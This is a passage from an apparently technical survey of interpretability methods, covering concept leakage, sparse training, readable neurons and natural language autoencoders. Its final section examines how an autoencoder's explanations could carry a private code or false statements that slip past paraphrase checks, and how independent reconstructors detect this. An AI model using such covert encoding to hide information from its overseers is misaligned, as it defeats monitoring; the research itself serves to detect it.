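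A jointly trained soft model can do better. Its unit could output 0.7 for red wings against water, 0.9 for red wings against trees and 0.1 for gray wings. After rounding, all these values are correct. But f can learn that values above 0.8 mean forest birds, and then it names all 100 birds correctly. Now a person looks at the wings and sets the unit to its true value, 1 or 0:

| | Marsh birds (50) | Forest birds (25) | Gray-winged birds (25) | Accuracy |
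|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky model, no corrections | marsh | forest | gray | 100% |
| Leaky model, true concept values | forest | forest | gray | 50% |
| Model without leakage | marsh | marsh | gray | 75% |

The person entered only true values, yet accuracy fell by half. The unit is perfectly readable but lacks causal validity.

Experiments confirm that soft values can carry such information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets in which the concept labels reveal nothing about the answer. A soft model still answered accurately, but switching to hard concepts lowered its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative labels. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take, since even rounded concepts can encode extra information in the pattern of 0s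 and 1s across many units. Independent training prevents f from learning to use such a code.

Leaked information can also come from other parts of the bird. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a prediction. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains why this matters for corrections. If a "curved beak" score tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the image, f learns to treat it as evidence of species. When a person corrects the score by looking at the beak, it no longer reflects those signs, but f still uses it as if it did.

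*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a medical case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If training causes the tumor-grade unit to encode signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that hidden information.

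### What corrections reveal about leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure the damage with an intervention score:

S_int = accuracy of a separate f trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model's own f on true concepts

In the bird example this is 75% − 50%, or 25 points. Comparing with a separately trained f matters because the concept list limits how accurate any model can be without leakage. They used the score to compare pairs of models that looked almost identical on ordinary measures:

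| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

They conclude that poor performance after corrections proves leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out. The bird example shows how the test can miss leakage. If the unit outputs 0.9 for marsh birds and 0.7 for forest birds, it carries just as much hidden information as before. But f now maps a 1 to "marsh bird", so accuracy with true concepts is 75% and S_int is zero.

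S_int seems to prove leakage only if the model predicts its concepts well. Suppose beak shape alone determines the answer, but the model can't detect beak shape. If wing color matches the answer 80% of the time, f will rely on wing color. Given true concepts, this f scores 80% and a separately trained f scores 100%, so S_int is 20 points even though no unit carries extra information.

Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one unit is

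CTL = (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y)

or zero if that is negative. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the bird example, H(y) is 1.5 bits. The true concept removes 0.81 bits of that and the leaky unit removes all of it, so CTL is 0.46. It is the same for both versions of the unit, including the one that S_int misses. A companion score measures extra information that units carry about other concepts.

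Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and S_int ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. This is limited support for CTL, since S_int misses some leakage. CTL's near-zero values for independently trained hard models, which can't leak, are more reassuring.

Lower concept supervision generally increased leakage in these experiments. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using an f too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9.

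CTL can't detect information that bypasses the concept units. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.002 for one design, against 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck. That design scores lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the units together add about the answer once the true concepts are known. If the wing unit also encodes beak shape, another concept on the list, CTL can count this as leakage while the conditional measure does not.

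### Penalties on extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The objective rewards a unit for encoding its concept but does not stop it from encoding more, so even a unit that encoded the entire image would satisfy it.

Their remedy penalizes information about the image that the concept label doesn't explain. For each unit's value zⱼ, this amounts to a squared distance from a target that depends only on the label:

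L_y + β · L_c + γ · Σ (zⱼ − t(cⱼ))²

For a yes-or-no concept, the target t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Red wings against water and red wings against trees have the same target, so the penalty pushes their values together. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which makes small differences harder for f to use.

To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues left known attributes off the concept list and estimated how much the units still revealed about them. The first two datasets contain simple scenes, and the others contain photographs:

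| Dataset | Uncertainty about task-relevant omitted attributes that the units remove, standard → strong penalty | Task accuracy, standard → strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

For the simple scenes, the penalty removed all the measured leakage. Accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts contain little information about the answer. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop should not count against the method, since the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the leakage remained, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a unit contains only its concept.

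Corrections generally worked better with the penalty. Standard models sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Models with a weak or medium penalty improved most, especially when only some concepts were corrected. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, corrections had almost the same effect on every method. A weak penalty did not reduce accuracy on the bird task, which was 78.3%.

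In February 2026, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, reported that a related penalty could raise accuracy. Their objective rewards information that the concepts C share with the answer Y and with the internal representation Z, and penalizes information they share with the image X. Training aims to maximize

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

A jointly trained soft model's accuracy on the bird task rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, another set of photographs, it rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, with small losses for some designs. As people corrected more groups of concepts, accuracy rose steadily for the penalized model but dipped partway through for the unpenalized soft model.

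These gains don't show that the penalty removed leakage. I(X; C) includes the legitimate information that a concept unit needs, and rewarding I(C; Y) can encourage leakage, because a leaky unit reveals more about the answer. Galliamov and colleagues found that standard models sometimes kept less information about the image than the penalized versions. Their leakage score, which measures information about other concepts, fell from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft model. But Parisini and colleagues had found that this score is well above zero even for hard models, which can't leak. The steadier response to corrections is better evidence that the penalty removed leakage.

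### Keeping the leak and making corrections work

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage makes these models impractical. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that has to recognize reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly unless the missing information reaches the label predictor f some other way.

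Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra information R supplies what the image reveals about the answer and the concepts don't:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization means that information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. In the bird example, the model could have a wing unit that is always 0 or 1 and a separate, unlabeled unit for the background. It would then name all 100 birds correctly before and after someone enters the true wing color.

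To make the model more accurate after its concepts are corrected, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss called L_int, which is the model's task loss when all its listed concepts have their true values. The main test used the bird dataset with only 22 of its usual 112 concepts. An independently trained model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unlabeled units, trained with L_int, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts raised its accuracy further, eventually above what the independently trained model reached with every concept correct.

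In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) confirmed that L_int matters in a related design, where correcting a concept also updates the unlabeled units that vary with it. With 500 unlabeled units, corrections hardly changed accuracy without L_int but improved it substantially with L_int.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that f weights most heavily for each species. The leaky model and the independent one shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models with different random starts. This suggests that the leaky model uses its concepts much as the independent one does. But the comparison leaves out the smaller weights, and with 500 unlabeled units, many of these could together determine an answer.

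The bird test is also weaker evidence about incomplete lists than it appears. Marcou and colleagues found that a simple classifier given the true values of the 22 concepts identifies 84.9% of the birds. Most of the shortfall in the model without leakage therefore comes from errors in predicting concepts, and unlabeled units may partly compensate for those errors. AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts is a clearer case, because the true concepts gave 76.2% accuracy while a model with 20 unlabeled units reached 91.8% from its own predictions.

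Labels can make a concept list look more complete than it is. In CUB, the standard bird dataset, every photo of a species has the same 112 labels, so entering all the true labels effectively identifies the species. The 2026 audit of where concept bottleneck accuracy comes from on CUB gives a reference accuracy of only about 37% for concepts alone.

### Partial corrections that make answers worse

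L_int trains a model for when someone corrects every concept, but users will often correct only a few. Suppose a bird has red wings and a red back, and the model predicts gray for both. If a user corrects only the wings, f receives red wings and a gray back, a combination that may never have occurred in training, and it may choose a third species. Correcting the back as well would give the right answer.

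In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues studied such cases in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Their coauthors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, who also coauthored the study by Parisini and colleagues.

They prove that corrections can do any amount of harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision, because f can learn to depend on the model's errors. For example, if the wing unit always misreads birds in shadow and an unlabeled unit detects shadow, f can learn to reverse the wing reading in shadow. It will then also reverse the true wing color when a person enters it.

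In their test on bird photos, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly lowered the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections at all. They then added a penalty for each correction that makes the loss worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

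This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%. Less complete concept lists led to more harm.

The 91.2% figure probably overstates the practical danger, because an order counts as harmful even if the increase in loss is tiny. But the loss is averaged over many photos, so a correction that helps on average can still worsen the prediction for a particular bird.

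### Whether the concepts must explain the whole answer

Both sides agree that many concept lists are incomplete and that leakage can interfere with corrections. They disagree about whether the named concepts must account for the model's whole answer.

Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to its concepts. By this definition, any other source of information is a defect. They conclude that a task is unsuitable for concept bottleneck models if no classifier can do it well from the true concepts and no further concept labels are available.

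Espinosa Zarlenga rejects that requirement and judges a model by the accuracy of its concepts and answers and by how it responds to corrections. On this view, a partial explanation is still useful, and avoiding leakage isn't worth a large loss of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

That last argument is weaker, because concepts can fully explain a model's predictions without fully describing the birds. If a model without leakage classifies a forest bird as a marsh bird, its one concept fully explains the mistake, because the model predicts "marsh bird" for every red wing. A leaky model may classify the bird correctly because of the trees behind it, but its concepts don't show this. It may then fail on a marsh bird in front of trees. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are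 a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem for neural networks in general.

The choice therefore depends on what someone needs from the concepts. A doctor who wants to fix a misread tumor grade could use a leaky model, provided tests show its partial corrections are safe. But the doctor can't learn from the listed concepts whether the recommendation depends on signs that the cancer has spread.

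## Changing the model itself to make it easier to read

An SAE has to fit whatever activations the target model produces. Researchers can also alter the target model so that its activations or weights are easier to interpret. If people then use the altered model, they need an accurate account of it. But if they keep using the original and only study the altered model in its place, the account may be wrong about the original.

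Changing a model to make it easier to read can also hide some of its features. Anthropic gave transformers an activation function called SoLU, which made more neurons readable. A forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, describes a suspicion that SoLU split features into two groups. Some lined up with neurons and dominated the activations. Others stayed spread across neurons at low values, where someone reading the neurons would miss them, and a later normalization step amplified them when no stronger feature was present.

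### Training a language model to suit an SAE

One approach adds the SAE's losses to the language model's own training loss. An experiment from 2024 tried this on a tiny GPT-2-style model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. The model had four layers and activations of 64 numbers, with SAEs before and after every layer. The model and the SAEs trained together to minimize

next-character loss + average over SAEs of λᵢ · (reconstruction error / activation length + sparsity penalty)

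Without the division by activation length, the model could lower the error just by shrinking its activations.

The experimenters then trained new SAEs on the finished model. With about 50 active latents, inserting them usually raised the loss less than inserting SAEs into an ordinary model, although the improvement was unreliable at one layer. The altered model's own loss was slightly lower than the ordinary model's, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting on a small dataset. Stronger penalties made the altered model's predictions worse.

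These gains don't show that the latents became more readable or more causally valid. A model could also become easier to reconstruct by merging several features into one direction. The experimenters saw no sign of this in the latents they examined, but they didn't test for it. The method also requires training the language model from scratch.

### Low-rank adaptation around a fixed SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) freeze a trained language model and a trained SAE, then train small corrections to the model's weight matrices. A layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + ABx, where A and B together have far fewer entries than W. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and those of the corrected model with the SAE inserted.

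On the Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of training removed 30% to 55% of the rise in loss. The method helped most when several SAEs were in place. With seven inserted at once into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 without the corrections and 2.78 with them. These improvements are averages, though, and in one test the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

Chen and colleagues also ran SAEBench on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The corrections covered layers before and after the SAE, so they could change when its latents fire:

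| Measure | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single latent on labeled concepts | 73.2% | 76.0% |
| Removing a misleading association by ablation | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| Ablating one concept without affecting others | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Readability | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The drop in readability is smaller than the variation Chanin found when repeating the same test on one SAE. The corrections improved steering only slightly. For four latents, including one for San Francisco, they increased steering's effect on the likelihood of matching text by 0.4 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, with little change for unrelated text.

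None of these tests compares the corrected model's mechanisms with the original's. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, which are equal throughout the training text. The original model outputs y, but the SAE reconstructs only x and sets y to zero. Training can repair the output by making the next layer use x instead, which brings the KL divergence from the original to zero on this text. Ablating the latent for x then changes the corrected model's output, although x had no effect on the output in the original model.

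Chen and colleagues checked whether the corrections sent the model down a different computational path. With the corrections, activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than without them. This is some evidence against a large change in the path, but the check wouldn't detect the swap from y to x, because every activation after the changed layer would match exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some uses require an unaltered model, and that they have not shown their method helps find more faithful circuits.

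The same problem can arise when an interpretability model replaces part of a network's computation. Cross-layer transcoders replace a network's MLP layers, which contain its neurons, with latents that can directly affect many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network with a known mechanism and finds that they can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts. This matches the network's behavior but misstates how it works.

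### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the model's computation simpler. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

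They looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that perform particular tasks. Each of their 20 tasks had two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches for the model's nodes, which are neurons and other single entries in its activations. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value on the training text. The training objective favored accurate answers and few nodes left on.

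Ablating everything outside a circuit left performance on its task nearly intact, so the circuit was sufficient for the task. It was also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another distinguishes double from single quotes, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string.

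Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than circuit size because the explanation predicted how the whole model would behave on new inputs.

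At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making the matrices larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

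They therefore tried to link sparse models to dense ones. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with small maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at each step. The losses penalized inaccurate translations and incorrect outputs when a computation began in one model and finished in the other.

Researchers tested a bridge between a sparse and a dense model by giving both a string that opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote-type node to its value for a single quote, then used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit for predicting a colon after "while True" had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that the dense model responds to the translated directions, but not that it uses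 the same circuits as the sparse model.

### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

Pruning a model down to a circuit can change what the remaining parts do. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. The circuits looked readable, but several tests suggested that they misrepresented the full model.

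Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger size was some warning that the task was nonsense.

Nodes also changed roles. In one pruned model, but not in the full model, a node's value at the last token depended on the gender of the first person in the sentence.

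The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second, but only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero.

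Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which requires that replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on ordinary text leaves performance unchanged.

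One commenter on Drori's post explained how pruning can mislead and proposed a harder test. Suppose three nodes add 2, 5 and −5 to the score of the right answer. Removing the last two leaves the score unchanged at 2, so the first node looks like the whole circuit. The harder test lets an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove. Removing only the node that adds 5 lowers the score to −3, which shows that the last two nodes matter.

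In a July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning. They ablated one nonzero weight at a time and had a language model describe the text on which this changed the predictions. A description could cover no more than half of the text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only on the remaining text recovered at most 25%.

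In the sparse model by Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a short description that reliably passed testing on new text. In two models with the same architecture, the figure was 9.6% for the one with sparse weights and 1.5% for the one with dense weights. Sparse training therefore seems to make the full model more readable, although most nonzero weights still lack a short description that passes. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

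### Reading the neurons that are already there

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this work may be unnecessary. Cammarata hypothesized that most neurons in well-built networks are already readable, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous examples of unreadable neurons.

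InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Retraining it with newer architectural features, but the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is some evidence against the idea that lack of space forces networks to combine unrelated features, because smaller versions should then have contained more arbitrary mixtures.

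In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as one function with offshoots, but ablating the neuron to remove one offshoot may also affect the rest.

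A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. The descriptions distinguished passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison, as the landmark example showed. In a more informative causal test, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations, which recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.

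They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

They then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, that is a lot to read for one token. This result is about sparsity and does not test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plan to check with a labeling study.

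Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons represent computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent related concepts.

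Readable neurons wouldn't necessarily make SAEs redundant. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models do compress features in the residual stream, where the need is greater. Many of the SAEs discussed so far work on that stream. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, since unexpected behavior is a main reason to study models.

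Neurons seem more competitive for steering than for detection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

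## Explanations in natural language

Latents and neurons need labels before anyone can read them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead uses one language model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. The text is easy to read, but it can contain many false statements even when the second model can rebuild the activation well from it.

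### How the two models train together

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. Each training step works as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers take its activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model. They rescale h to length 1.
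2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, gets a fixed prompt in which a scaled-up h takes the place of one token's vector. It writes an explanation z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from, reads only z and outputs a reconstruction ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of separate words and the error has no gradient through them. In the public version, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and each gets the reward −‖h − ĥ‖². Training makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

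Because both vectors have length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ). Suppose the text is about greyhounds. One explanation describes a cat show and leads to a cosine of 0.9, for a reward of −0.2. Another correctly describes greyhounds but leads to a cosine of 0.7, for a reward of −0.6, so training favors the incorrect explanation.

### Where the readability comes from

Nothing in this reward requires text that people can understand. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that reconstruction scores can't detect a consistent change in what words mean. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ an operation that swaps "cat" and "dog" throughout a text. If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

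R(σ(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but people who read the explanations will think that texts about cats are about dogs.

Readability comes from two additions, a warm start and a penalty for drifting away from it. The warm start is necessary because a fresh copy of the target model has not been trained to take an activation in place of a token's vector, and writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answer from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from Claude's answer. Claude received no activations, so the verbalizer starts out imitating guesses based on the text.

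The warm start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without it, the explanations became garbled while FVE rose. With the warm start, the explanations kept Claude's style of short paragraphs with topic headings through the rest of training.

The penalty uses the KL divergence to keep the verbalizer's word choices close to those it made after the warm start. Training the verbalizer then amounts to maximizing the average of

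−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL(current verbalizer, warm-started verbalizer)

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) sets β to 0.01 in a later version for Qwen3-8B. The penalty discourages the swap of "cat" and "dog", because the warm-started verbalizer would rarely write "dog" for a text about cats. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so it is small for an invented name that the warm-started verbalizer was already likely to produce.

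### Measurements on Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and these NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. As training progressed, the explanations also became more useful for answering questions about the text and the target model's behavior, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

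The explanations' writing quality declined steadily. They also made many false claims about the input text, known as confabulations, at a roughly constant rate. These claims were often related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true if they described a text's broad theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once.

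The rate of false claims didn't fall during training, even though deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference between the two effects was noisy.

### What a paraphrase test can detect

A verbalizer could encode information in details that readers ignore, such as the order of its points. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Summarizing them in two or three sentences caused a large drop, but a summary also removes information that any reader could see.

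This test detects a code only if the rewriting destroys it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "big" for texts about sports and "large" for texts about music. A paraphrase mixes up the two words, so FVE falls. Suppose instead that whenever a text is about taxes, the verbalizer falsely claims that it mentions a rabbit. The French translation still mentions a rabbit, so the reconstructor can recover the tax theme and FVE hardly changes. The results are therefore good evidence against codes in the wording, but not against false statements that the two models use as signals.

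A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer can help detect such signals. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the true content of every activation is known. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Between 53% and 89% of the statements in the affected positions influenced the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% influenced an independent one. True statements kept their influence on the independent reconstructor, so it wasn't simply worse at reading.

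Denamganaï made a similar comparison for two of Anthropic's public NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did no worse than the original, which suggests that the explanations don't rely on a private code. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests.

### Steering by editing the explanation

An NLA can also turn a change in wording into a steering vector. If z is the original explanation and z′ the edited one, the direction is Δ = R(z′) − R(z), and the edit is

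h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

This keeps the original activation, including whatever the explanation left out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered at that one token. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

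Since the edited explanation contains "mouse", the vector may simply make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token in the system prompt, then steered at that token with the average vector from five such edits. Odd answers became much more common, and increased more than they did with a random vector.

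The random-vector control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. However, the original behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

In November 2026, Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger test on Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts its reasoning with a paragraph that starts with "Wait". Explanations usually end by predicting what comes next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one of renewed doubt or of continued calculation, and added the resulting vector once, at a paragraph break. The table shows how often the next paragraph expressed doubt:

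| Vector added | Break before an ordinary paragraph | Break before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continued calculation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits had the effect their wording implies, even though this NLA's FVE was only 0.30 on reasoning text, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. A poor reconstruction can therefore still supply a useful direction. Vitenko kept the steering strength low because stronger vectors suppressed doubt regardless of the edit.

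Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 points in one solution and added the average throughout new solutions. On GSM8K, this shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Asking the model to be concise shortened the output by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy. On competition problems, adding the average shortened the output by 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, perhaps because the model needed more of its checks.

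Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed. But a successful edit mainly tests whether the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction with the right effect. The direction might work even if the verbalizer's original claim was false. Vitenko acknowledges not testing whether hand-written text, without any explanation of an activation, would have worked as well.

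### Starting from false explanations

If the warm start makes explanations readable, it may also determine how true they are. A July 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start.

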